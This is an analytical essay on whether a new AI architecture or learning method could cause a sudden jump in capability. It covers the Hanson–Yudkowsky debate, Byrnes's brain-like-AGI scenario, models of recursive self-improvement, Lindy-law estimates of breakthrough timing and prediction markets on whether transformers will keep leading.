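Some of the predictions in the debate are clear enough to check.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Systems that learn from data have overtaken it |
| Will software copies of human brains come before other advanced AI? | Slightly more likely than not | No | Other AI is far ahead |
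| Will improvements to one AI transfer easily to others? | Yes, as designs become standard | Mostly not | Most developers use transformers and adopt one another's methods |
| How much does computing power matter? | A great deal | Less than algorithms; a 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | The leading systems need vast amounts |

A later attempt to score these and several vaguer predictions put Hanson slightly ahead, but readers disputed many of the judgments. Some defended Yudkowsky on compute by pointing out that running a trained model takes far less than training it. But the models that fit on a home computer have been much weaker than the leading ones, and Yudkowsky's estimate was for a mind at the human level. He has also suggested that AI needs so much compute because researchers haven't been clever enough to find better algorithms. This could be right, but nobody can test it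 until someone finds such algorithms.

Readers also questioned another point scored for Hanson, that AIs can share what they have learned. Researchers can average the weights of two models, but this generally works only if the models began their training together, and developers have mostly trained each new model from scratch. But a small model can learn from a larger one's output with little compute, as DistilBERT did, so the barriers to sharing are lower than Yudkowsky expected.

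The most damaging objection to Hanson is that he expected intelligence to need many specialized parts, which is why he had admired Cyc. He probably would not have predicted that one network, trained to predict text, could translate, write programs and answer legal questions. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who thinks deep learning shows that training a whole system at once works better than assembling it from designed parts. Hanson replies that even the best systems have a lot of internal structure and that broader ones will need more.

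Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the combination that worked, which was a general learning method supplied with large amounts of human content and compute. Yudkowsky was right that such a method would beat knowledge entered by hand, but he underestimated how much content and compute it would need. Hanson was right that both would matter, but a learning algorithm extracted most of the content from text that people had written for other purposes. The newer practice of paying experts for examples, one profession at a time, is closer to what he had in mind.

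It is still hard to say whether language models came from a few insights or many, because people count them differently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as a large number of small improvements on GPT-3. Others see GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as essentially one design with more and more compute, plus one or two new ideas. The first team to build a system often needs hundreds of fixes that later teams can leave out once they understand which parts matter. A design can therefore look simple in hindsight even though its inventors needed many small insights. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on how many insights the first team needs.

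## How fast a discovery would change the pace, and who would benefit

Even if large insights remain undiscovered, finding one wouldn't necessarily cause a jump in AI progress or give its finder a lead. Someone would still have to turn the insight into a capable system, and rivals might copy it in the meantime. How quickly either happens depends a good deal on how much computing power the new method needs.

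### From a first version to a finished system

Researchers usually begin with a small version of a new design, which is cheap to build but may look unpromising. A design with a steeper scaling curve can start out worse than the transformer, and a system that learns from scratch will at first do far less than a language model trained on much of the web. Either could go years without serious funding, while a design that wins in small tests will move to larger versions much faster.

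Next, someone has to show that the advantage survives at larger scale. MiniMax saw its hybrid's weakness in multi-hop reasoning only in bigger models. Large companies have the compute for such tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Training a new design five times, with compute rising tenfold each time from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, would take about 11 percent of the compute of a single run at 10<sup>25</sup>. Most university groups would need a partner to run these tests and would have to share their discovery with it.

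A new design also needs supporting parts and software, and it has to run efficiently on existing chips. Mamba and MiniMax's hybrid both had trouble with these requirements. A design close to the transformer can reuse most existing tools. AI can now do some of the remaining work, as an early version of Kimi K3 did for Moonshot.

A full training run can then start quickly if the method suits chips that companies already own. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He says developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. But his list of landmark discoveries includes training on human feedback in 2022, so ChatGPT needed at least one more idea as well as bigger computers, and the next architecture might also need further ideas.

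Other companies could start using a new architecture well after AI companies do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But the developer can use a new system in its own research immediately, so AI progress could speed up long before the economy does.

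### Byrnes's case for a jump

Byrnes expects the brain-like learning method he has in mind to pass through these stages extremely fast. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once it does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks this would take two years at most, and that a single training run might pass both points within a week. In AI 2027, a scenario based on language models, researchers and AIs put in millions of person-years to make the same progress.

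Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before a system reaches human understanding. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates people, while a system that starts from nothing, as AlphaZero did, has to get there by itself. If it can do that, Byrnes argues, more training should take it further with little extra research. Its developers could also make it larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn. If the developers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 existing papers about the brain. He doesn't think the AI would have to improve itself for any of this to happen.

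The compute would be cheap. Byrnes guesses that training such a system would take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which is about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs. A commenter on his essay starts from a higher figure, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs, a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. The commenter estimates that a run of that size would cost about $200,000, falling to about $30,000 within five years.

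That price implies 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per dollar. An H100, a common data-center chip, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, or 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour, so the estimate is right if an H100 costs about a dollar an hour. At $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $520,000, which a small company could still afford. The lifetime figure is much less certain than the price. It corresponds to a brain doing about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for 30 years, and nobody knows whether AI would need more or less. The price also excludes failed experiments before the successful run.

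Byrnes's suggestion that one gaming card would be enough is harder to accept. His *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* puts the speed of a leading gaming card at 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. At that speed, training would take 7.6 years with his own compute budget and 115 years with the lifetime figure. He does say that researchers would in practice use ten or more H100s, and about 40 could finish the smaller run in the two weeks he expects. A commenter on the essay objects that the brain's operations are very sparse and that graphics processors handle such circuits differently, so even 40 may be too few.

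Existing data centers make a jump more plausible. If a small group showed that the method worked with 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs, any company able to repeat GPT-4's training run could immediately use a thousand times as much compute on it. The total computing power of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the later the discovery comes, the more compute will be available.

### Would weaker versions be useful first?

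In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter named Ryan argues that people would first build a weaker version of the new method, find uses for it and combine it with language models. He expects someone to use a large cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. In his view, progress might speed up, but people would see it coming and invest.

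Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher known for expecting gradual progress, makes a related argument. As Byrnes presents it, developers can make AI bigger, run it faster or copy it before it reaches human level, to compensate for whatever it still lacks, so it should become useful step by step. Byrnes replies that something would then have to hold the AI back for a long time after it first became useful, and he can't see what would.

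Ryan's answer is efficiency. The first working version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. He uses AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much compute separates a skilled player from a superhuman one. He puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it, so the system has to gain 5.5. AlphaGo Zero seems to have gained two to four for each tenfold increase in compute, which would require roughly 24 to 560 times as much. But for AIs approaching the best humans in general, Ryan expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase:

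$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a 38,000-fold increase takes just over four years. That would be fast but gradual. However, a method that first worked on a few dozen chips could gain a factor of 1,000 immediately by using existing data centers, and the rest would take about a year and a half of ordinary progress. Existing compute therefore weakens the argument for a gradual climb, even if Ryan is right about how much compute the system would need.

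Another commenter argues from evolution, which keeps a change only if it helps. If the brain's method consists of 20 innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, so AI researchers who find a few of them should get something useful too. But researchers may not find them in the order evolution did. According to a further comment, someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in place. Most of the value might also come from one of the 20.

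Byrnes accepts that weaker versions would come first, but thinks nobody would care about them, because they would have to do something language models can't, and that gets harder as language models improve. He also doubts that developers could graft parts of the new method onto language models. The record of proposed transformer replacements suggests they could, since developers adopted linear attention this way, a few layers at a time. But linear attention changed only one operation, and a new way of learning might be harder to mix in.

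### Would progress continue at the same rate?

Alexander expects a new paradigm to make little difference to the trend in AI progress. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that past paradigms mattered because they let scaling continue after older methods stopped benefiting from it. He thinks companies won't risk switching as long as language models keep improving with scale. If the models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then progress to resume where it stopped, at the same rate.

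The two most recent candidates don't clearly follow this pattern. Ho and colleagues found only weak evidence that progress sped up after the transformer, which fits Alexander's account. But the best score on Epoch's index has risen much faster since the first reasoning models came out, though those models may explain only part of the change. Companies also adopted reasoning training while ordinary scaling was still working, which Alexander's account doesn't predict.

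A new architecture could change the pace of progress, but a better scaling exponent alone wouldn't change it drastically. With compute growing fourfold a year, reducible loss falls 9.2 percent a year at an exponent of 0.07 and 11.7 percent at 0.09. An improvement in the exponent as large as the one from LSTM to transformer would therefore speed up this decline by somewhat more than a quarter.

A laboratory that adopts such a design late also gets a one-time gain. In the earlier example, the steeper design multiplied effective compute by 43 at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that equals a year and a half of progress, and a gain of 1,000 would equal almost three years. This calculation doesn't apply to Byrnes's scenario, because he thinks no amount of compute would let a language model do what his system could.

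### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) offers some guidance on how often technologies jump. Grace's team at AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives. They extended each trend forward and counted how many years of progress at the past rate each new record represented.

| Size of the jump | Events |
|---|---|
| More than 100 years of progress, clearly off the trend | 10 |
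| 10 to 100 years, clearly off the trend | 5 |
| At least 10 years, but on a trend too unclear to be sure | 48 |

About 32 percent of the trends had at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress, and these jumps supplied on average 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The true rates are probably lower, because the team chose many of the trends after people suggested they were likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and gives a rough guess that only about 4 would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard.

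The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners, but it couldn't fly far. Planes became faster every year without affecting the record for crossing the ocean, because none had the range. The first one that did was about four times as fast as a liner. A new kind of AI might similarly improve for years without beating language models at anything, then quickly overtake them at many tasks. That would fit Byrnes's forecast. But the plane that crossed was a modified bomber, so aircraft had found a use and attracted investment well before they beat ships, as Byrnes's critics would expect.

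Jumps were also much more common in particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Grace counts an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for product features and 0.7 for everything else. The best explosives before nuclear weapons were about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, but they weren't clearly cheaper for the same destruction. Similarly, in AI, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within six months, while Epoch's broader index stayed on trend.

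Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump. However, measuring jumps in years of progress sets a very high bar for a field that moves this fast. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 60 billion. A discovery that made training 1,000 times as efficient would fall far short of that, even though researchers would call it a breakthrough.

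The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a sudden gain in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Who would get the lead

An improvement that gives everyone the same factor leaves their relative positions unchanged, while one whose gain grows with scale favors whoever has the most compute. Suppose that one laboratory has 100 times as much compute as another, and both switch from the design with an exponent of 0.07 to the one with 0.09. To match their new results with the old design, the larger laboratory would need about 373 times as much compute as the smaller one:

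$$100^{0.09/0.07} \approx 373$$

Both laboratories improve when they switch to the new design, but the smaller one's reducible loss, which was 38 percent higher than its rival's before the switch, is 51 percent higher afterwards. If the new design is worse than the old one below some scale, the smaller laboratory may have no reason to adopt it.

A small group that discovered a new architecture would have trouble keeping its lead. It would have to raise a lot of money or join a large company, and a rival with more chips could copy the idea and overtake it. For example, researchers at Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

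A method that needs little compute could benefit many more groups. Byrnes thinks that once people knew how the brain-like system he describes worked, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one. Whoever discovered such a method could develop it without investors, but would quickly lose the lead if it leaked.

Secrecy doesn't seem to protect ideas in AI for long. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model about four months after OpenAI released o1, although OpenAI hadn't published its training method. But this is only one case, and reasoning training was easy to add to an existing model. A method that needs unfamiliar software and training might take longer to copy. Rivals can also study and learn from a system's output if its developer sells access to it, but not if the developer keeps it private.

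A lead matters more when progress is faster. When the best systems gain 15 index points a year, a four-month lead amounts to 5 points. If the pace tripled, it would amount to 15. In Byrnes's scenario, four months could be enough to go from an unimpressive system to a superhuman one, so whoever found the method might gain a decisive advantage even if rivals copied as fast as they do now. He thinks developers could slow this down only if they kept the method very secret and one group was far ahead, and even then only by months. Publishing the method would remove the lead but make the jump sharper, because many groups would be working on it at once.

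### AI systems as researchers

AI could shorten the early stages by doing the research itself, and each discovery could then produce a better AI researcher. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would cause a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human staff or compute. Their condition is:

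$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

*r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is set at 1. *c* is the number of points a model gains on Epoch's index when efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), which is about 6.5. *e* is the proportional increase in research productivity from each extra point. For the product of all three to exceed 1, *e* must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

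If *r* is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, because further improvements become harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. At 15 percent per point, that roughly doubles research productivity, so the process can sustain itself.

To estimate the actual figure, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. The leading Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave little measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. A doubling of efficiency would then raise productivity by only about 48 percent, so the feedback would fade without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't accelerating in a self-sustaining way now, though the feedback seems to be strengthening.

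This conclusion depends on some very uncertain numbers. Ho's best guess is that AI software improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4 percent, too little even for the lower threshold. An average over 16 points is also weak evidence about the next one, which may be worth more. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's coauthors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

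Other evidence from 2026 shows AI doing more of the research. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses AI, not how much its research benefits.

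Finding a new architecture may be among the last things that AI speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when it makes existing code run faster. Checking an architecture means training it, probably at several sizes. Suppose testing a design takes two weeks of programming and eight weeks on the chips. An AI that did the programming instantly would cut the total from ten weeks to eight. It could help more by choosing better designs to test, but that takes the kind of research judgment that Cunningham and colleagues think AI may be slow to acquire. They also allow that an AI merely pursuing higher benchmark scores might stumble on a much more sample-efficient way to learn.

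Compute could limit the benefit even after a discovery. The paper illustrates this with an extreme model in which *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 adds nothing more until somebody builds more computers. Real algorithms are probably less restricted than this. Past improvements may have favored large scale because laboratories expected to have more compute and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work with the compute they already have.

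Feedback also takes time, because an AI that finds a better design can't use it until someone has trained the next model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay as a separate quantity. Ord shows that growth can't rise towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If every round needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four rounds a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, for instance if the first round doubled a system's efficiency, the second quadrupled it and the third raised it eightfold. A learning method that could train a new system in two weeks would allow 26 rounds a year.

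## Whether anyone could foresee the next breakthrough

People can predict whether a breakthrough will come, when, what kind it will be, or which existing proposal will turn out to be it, and they often make one of these predictions without the others. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman telling a room of students that he would bet on another architecture as big a gain as the transformer was over the LSTM, without specifying its date or design. Scott Alexander estimates dates without describing the discovery. LeCun describes a kind of system, one with a world model, and the AI company Pathway says it already has a successor to the transformer.

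It is possible to estimate roughly when the next breakthrough will come, though the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough. It is harder to predict what kind of breakthrough it will be. Experiments can test an existing proposal, but small, cheap experiments may produce misleading results.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper claimed in 1957 to have shown by logic alone that nobody can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes his preface, summarizes his argument. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. So nobody can predict history, to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. In AI, for example, anyone who could have written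 down the transformer's equations in 2015 and explained why they would work would have invented the transformer two years early.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it, but that doesn't show how much of it there will be or stop anyone from guessing parts of it correctly. The article also mentions a more modest reply, that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. At the beginning of the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. LeCun's world model is a similar but much more detailed outline.

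Popper's argument is about the content of a discovery, and a forecaster can estimate when a discovery will come without knowing its content. Similarly, an insurance company can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Popper might not have accepted the comparison, because he also distrusted forecasts based on trends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a trend, unlike a scientific law, can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. AI research is neither isolated nor repetitive, and its budgets, staff and computers have all grown enormously since 2017. Estimates of timing are therefore possible but should have wide margins of error.

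An existing proposal is different because its content is already known, even though its performance at scale is not. A forecast such as "if someone trains this design with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, its loss will be about this much" is conditional, and Popper regarded conditional predictions as the normal kind in science. Researchers can make such predictions from scaling curves as long as the curves stay straight.

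### Alexander's rule for timing

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates the wait for the next breakthrough with Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an advance as large. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects to wait sixteen years for an advance of that size. He gives a 25 percent chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within five.

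His figures fit a simple formula, in which *t* is the time since the last advance and *x* is the further wait:

$$P(\text{wait longer than } x) = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

To derive it, suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. The fraction of the gap that has already passed, *u*, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If *t* years have passed, the whole gap lasts *t/u* years and the remaining wait is *t/u − t*. The wait is longer than *x* years when *u* is smaller than *t/(t + x)*, which has probability *t/(t + x)*.

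The formula equals one half when *x = t*, so the median wait is *t*. It equals three quarters when *x = t/3*, which is 3 years when *t* is 9 and about 5.3 years when *t* is 16.

| Time from now | Chance of an advance as large as the transformer (*t* = 9) | Chance of one as large as deep learning (*t* = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 6% |
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
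| 30 years | 77% | 65% |

The formula also gives a 10 percent chance that the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer will take more than 81 years, and the average wait is infinite. Alexander uses only the shorter waits. He argues that people who think human-level AI needs a new paradigm still can't treat it as remote, because a 25 percent chance within three to five years roughly matches the timelines of people who think language models will be enough.

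However, the rule estimates when *some* advance as large as the transformer will arrive, while a skeptic such as Byrnes is waiting for a particular one. If only a third of such advances would supply what language models lack, the chance of getting the right one within three years is about 8 percent, not 25.

#### The choice of landmarks

Alexander's landmarks are early neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. The list leaves out the LSTM, among others, and its dates are debatable. Ho and Berg think it plausible that, on some benchmarks, reasoning training was as large an advance as the transformer. If so, *t* is only 2, the median wait falls to two years, and there is a 25 percent chance of another such advance within eight months. Anyone who counts Moonshot's hybrid,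 Kimi K3, as a comparable change of architecture would have to measure *t* from July 2026.

Another option is to use several landmarks at once. If advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and *n* of them came in the past *T* years, a standard calculation that starts with no information about the rate gives:

$$P(\text{wait longer than } x) = \left(\frac{T}{T+x}\right)^{n}$$

With *n* = 1 this is Alexander's rule. Counting the transformer, human feedback and reasoning as three advances in the sixteen years since 2010 gives a median wait of about 4.2 years for the next one, and a 25 percent chance that it comes within 1.6 years. These would be smaller advances on average, so the shorter wait doesn't contradict Alexander's rule. But the result depends more on which advances the forecaster counts than on the mathematics.

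#### The form of the rule

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises similar doubts about Lindy's law in general, over how to define the thing that lasts, what proportion of its age to use and how often to update the forecast. The rule gives a 1/(*t* + 1) chance of an advance in the coming year, where *t* is the number of years since the last one. Oddly, updating the forecast lowers that chance for as long as nothing happens, so it is lowest just before the next advance. In 2009, 42 years after the previous landmark on Alexander's list, the rule would have given an advance like deep learning about a 2 percent chance of arriving within a year. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given an 89 percent chance of another advance as large by 2026.

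A natural alternative is to assume that breakthroughs arrive at a constant, known rate. If transformer-sized advances came at random, once every nine years on average, there would be a 25 percent chance of one within 2.6 years, a 50 percent chance within 6.2 years and a 90 percent chance within 21 years. Alexander's near-term figures therefore don't depend much on the form of his rule, but his long-term ones do, since his formula takes 81 years to reach 90 percent.

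#### More researchers

Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first, which would make the next one slower. He replies that fields usually gain researchers as they age, and that the two effects tend to cancel. He thinks the next AI advance will come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast and AI will increasingly do research too. He therefore treats the law's prediction as an upper bound on the wait, though he gives no figures.

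Suppose, for illustration, that research effort grows by 20 percent a year. Over the past nine years, researchers would have done about 4.4 years' worth of work at today's rate, and they would do that much again in the next 3.2 years. If the rule counted effort instead of calendar time, the median wait would therefore fall from nine years to 3.2. But if the next advance takes five times as much work as the last, the median returns to almost nine years, and if it takes more than that, Alexander's upper bound fails.

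Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that improvements get harder to find. Most of the new researchers may also be refining transformers. One trader on *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, stopped betting against the transformer, expecting AI research to mostly abandon the search for architectures in favor of better reinforcement learning. If so, growth in the field as a whole wouldn't bring a new architecture much closer.

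### Spotting a large advance in a small test

Pathway's claim is a current example of how hard it is to judge an existing proposal. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, the company published a "post-transformer" model called BDH-CQ in August 2026. With only 150 million weights, it solved almost 30 percent of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 benchmark. A small OpenAI model on a low setting did slightly better at about 11 times the cost, and many other models have scored far higher. Pathway's researchers say their results imply that the model could become significantly more capable with size.

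A design that scores well at one small size might improve faster than transformers as it grows, improve at the same rate, or level off. A laboratory might also mistakenly drop a design with a steeper scaling curve because it lost a single small test.

Measuring the slope is a better test, and in principle it can take little compute. Suppose a laboratory trains two designs, with scaling exponents of 0.07 and 0.09, at 10<sup>16</sup>, 10<sup>17</sup>, 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs each, and chance shifts each measured reducible loss by about 1 percent. The typical error in the difference between the exponents is about 0.003, so the true difference of 0.02 would be easy to detect. The eight runs together would take about 2.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, slightly less than the larger translation model in the original transformer paper.

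Systematic errors are harder to deal with than chance errors, though. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for transformers and know much less about how to train a new design, especially at larger sizes. If poor settings raise the new design's reducible loss by 10 percent in its largest run, the measured difference in exponents falls from 0.02 to less than 0.008. A weakness can also stay hidden until models get bigger, as MiniMax found with its hybrid. Small experiments can therefore help researchers choose which designs to test at large scale, but they can't replace the large-scale test.

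Someone still has to pay for the large run. On Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, one trader explained in a comment that they bet on the transformer partly because they would be surprised if laboratories spent that much on an untried architecture. More money is now available for alternatives, which makes a large test of one more likely. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes prominent researchers who have left leading AI companies to pursue other approaches. Some favor world models, some pure reinforcement learning, and others a combination of neural networks and explicit rules. Their wide disagreement suggests that nobody can yet predict with much confidence what kind of breakthrough will come next.

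### Recognizing a deep insight beforehand

Laboratories would need fewer expensive tests if researchers could tell a deep insight from a clever trick in advance. The person who scored the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky suggested that Yudkowsky's outlook implies they can, while Hanson's implies they can't. This was the scorer's impression of their general attitudes, not a prediction either had made. The scorer thought people often don't know which is which.

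"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, made fairly narrow claims despite its bold title. It reported better translations with less training, and its English-to-German score beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. It also showed that the model could analyze the grammar of sentences. Vaswani and colleagues planned to try the model on images, audio and video, and transformers later worked well on all three.

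"Attention Is All You Need" anticipated uses for the transformer well beyond translation, but it did not predict that transformers trained on general text would hold conversations or write software. It also did not measure whether the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of that advantage appeared only after other people had built much larger models.

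Other researchers took the paper seriously but didn't treat it as the most important of its year. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it as a poster and gave its best-paper awards to other work. Researchers still adopted the transformer quickly. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it about a year after the paper appeared, and Google's BERT followed a few months later. Adopting it took little foresight, because the transformer already led on a test that researchers cared about and ran well on the chips they had. A design that began behind the LSTM would have had neither advantage.

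In 2015, Olah correctly predicted that attention would be important, but he did not foresee the architecture that would use it.

People can also easily remember the one promising idea that succeeded and forget the others. At the same conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and two colleagues presented capsule networks, which group units to represent an object together with its position and angle. The idea attracted a lot of attention, partly because of Hinton's reputation, but never replaced standard designs. Most of the published transformer modifications that Narang and colleagues tested were disappointing too. Researchers seem able to recognize a promising idea but much less able to predict how large an advance it will be.

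### The Rush–Frankle wager

Jonathan Frankle made a much simpler prediction in a public bet with Sasha Rush, that a "Transformer-like model" will still lead in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on January 1, 2027. Rush bet that it won't.

Traders on Manifold's copy of the wager gave Frankle's side a 56 percent chance in August 2025 and a 64 percent chance on April 19, 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users will_aldred and elifland asked much the same thing in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024). Forecasters put the chance at 72 percent in October 2024, when there were 13 of them, and at 98 percent in November 2025, when there were 19.

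The difference in dates doesn't explain the gap between the sites, because Manifold was at 56 percent only three months before Metaculus was at 98. The wording doesn't explain it either, because Metaculus forecasters were more confident even though their question's term, "transformer models", is if anything stricter than "Transformer-like". Both groups are small, and traders may be unsure how the wager's judges will treat borderline designs. But someone certain that Frankle would win could have bought at 64 percent and made a 56 percent profit by January, so at least some of the doubt on Manifold was probably real.

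Alexander's rule would have given a rough chance of 77 percent in October 2024, and 88 percent in November 2025, that no comparable advance would come before the deadline. The chance that transformers still lead should be higher, because a new design would also need time to overtake them on most benchmarks. That makes the later Metaculus forecast look more reasonable than Manifold's.

What counts as "transformer-like" could matter more than any of this. When a trader asked about mixture of experts, another passed on Rush's answer that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. A question about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, received no clear answer. Other Manifold questions do define their terms, in quite different ways:

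- Manifold's question about the best language model by 2026 counts anything still recognizable as a modified transformer. A successor would have to differ from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks.
- Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* accepts recurrent layers if the model combines them with self-attention.
- Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention layers to do most of the mixing of information between tokens, but includes linear attention.
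- Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* treats a significant fusion of a transformer with other components as new. The model must also match ordinary transformers on most tasks and clearly beat them in some important way.

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Likely ruling on a hybrid like Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model by 2026 is a transformer | 97% | December 2025 | Transformer |
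| Most capable multimodal model at the end of 2027 is transformer-like | 63% | October 2025 | Transformer-like |
| First AGI is a transformer | 44% | February 2026 | Transformer, if its recurrent layers count as linear attention |
| Significant new frontier architecture by the end of 2026 | 27% | April 2026 | Possibly new |

A model that mixes a few attention layers with many Mamba layers is harder to classify. It would probably count as transformer-like under the multimodal question, but it would not qualify under the AGI question unless Mamba counts as a form of attention. The mathematics doesn't settle whether Mamba does, because researchers can write some state-space models as a special case of linear attention.

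If most of the leading models on January 1 are ordinary transformers or hybrids like K3, Frankle should win unless "transformer-like" is read strictly. But outsiders can't check the designs of the leading closed models. The multimodal question's author plans to wait for information about the winning model's architecture before settling it. Rush and Frankle may have to do the same, or judge the wager without knowing how the leading models are designed.
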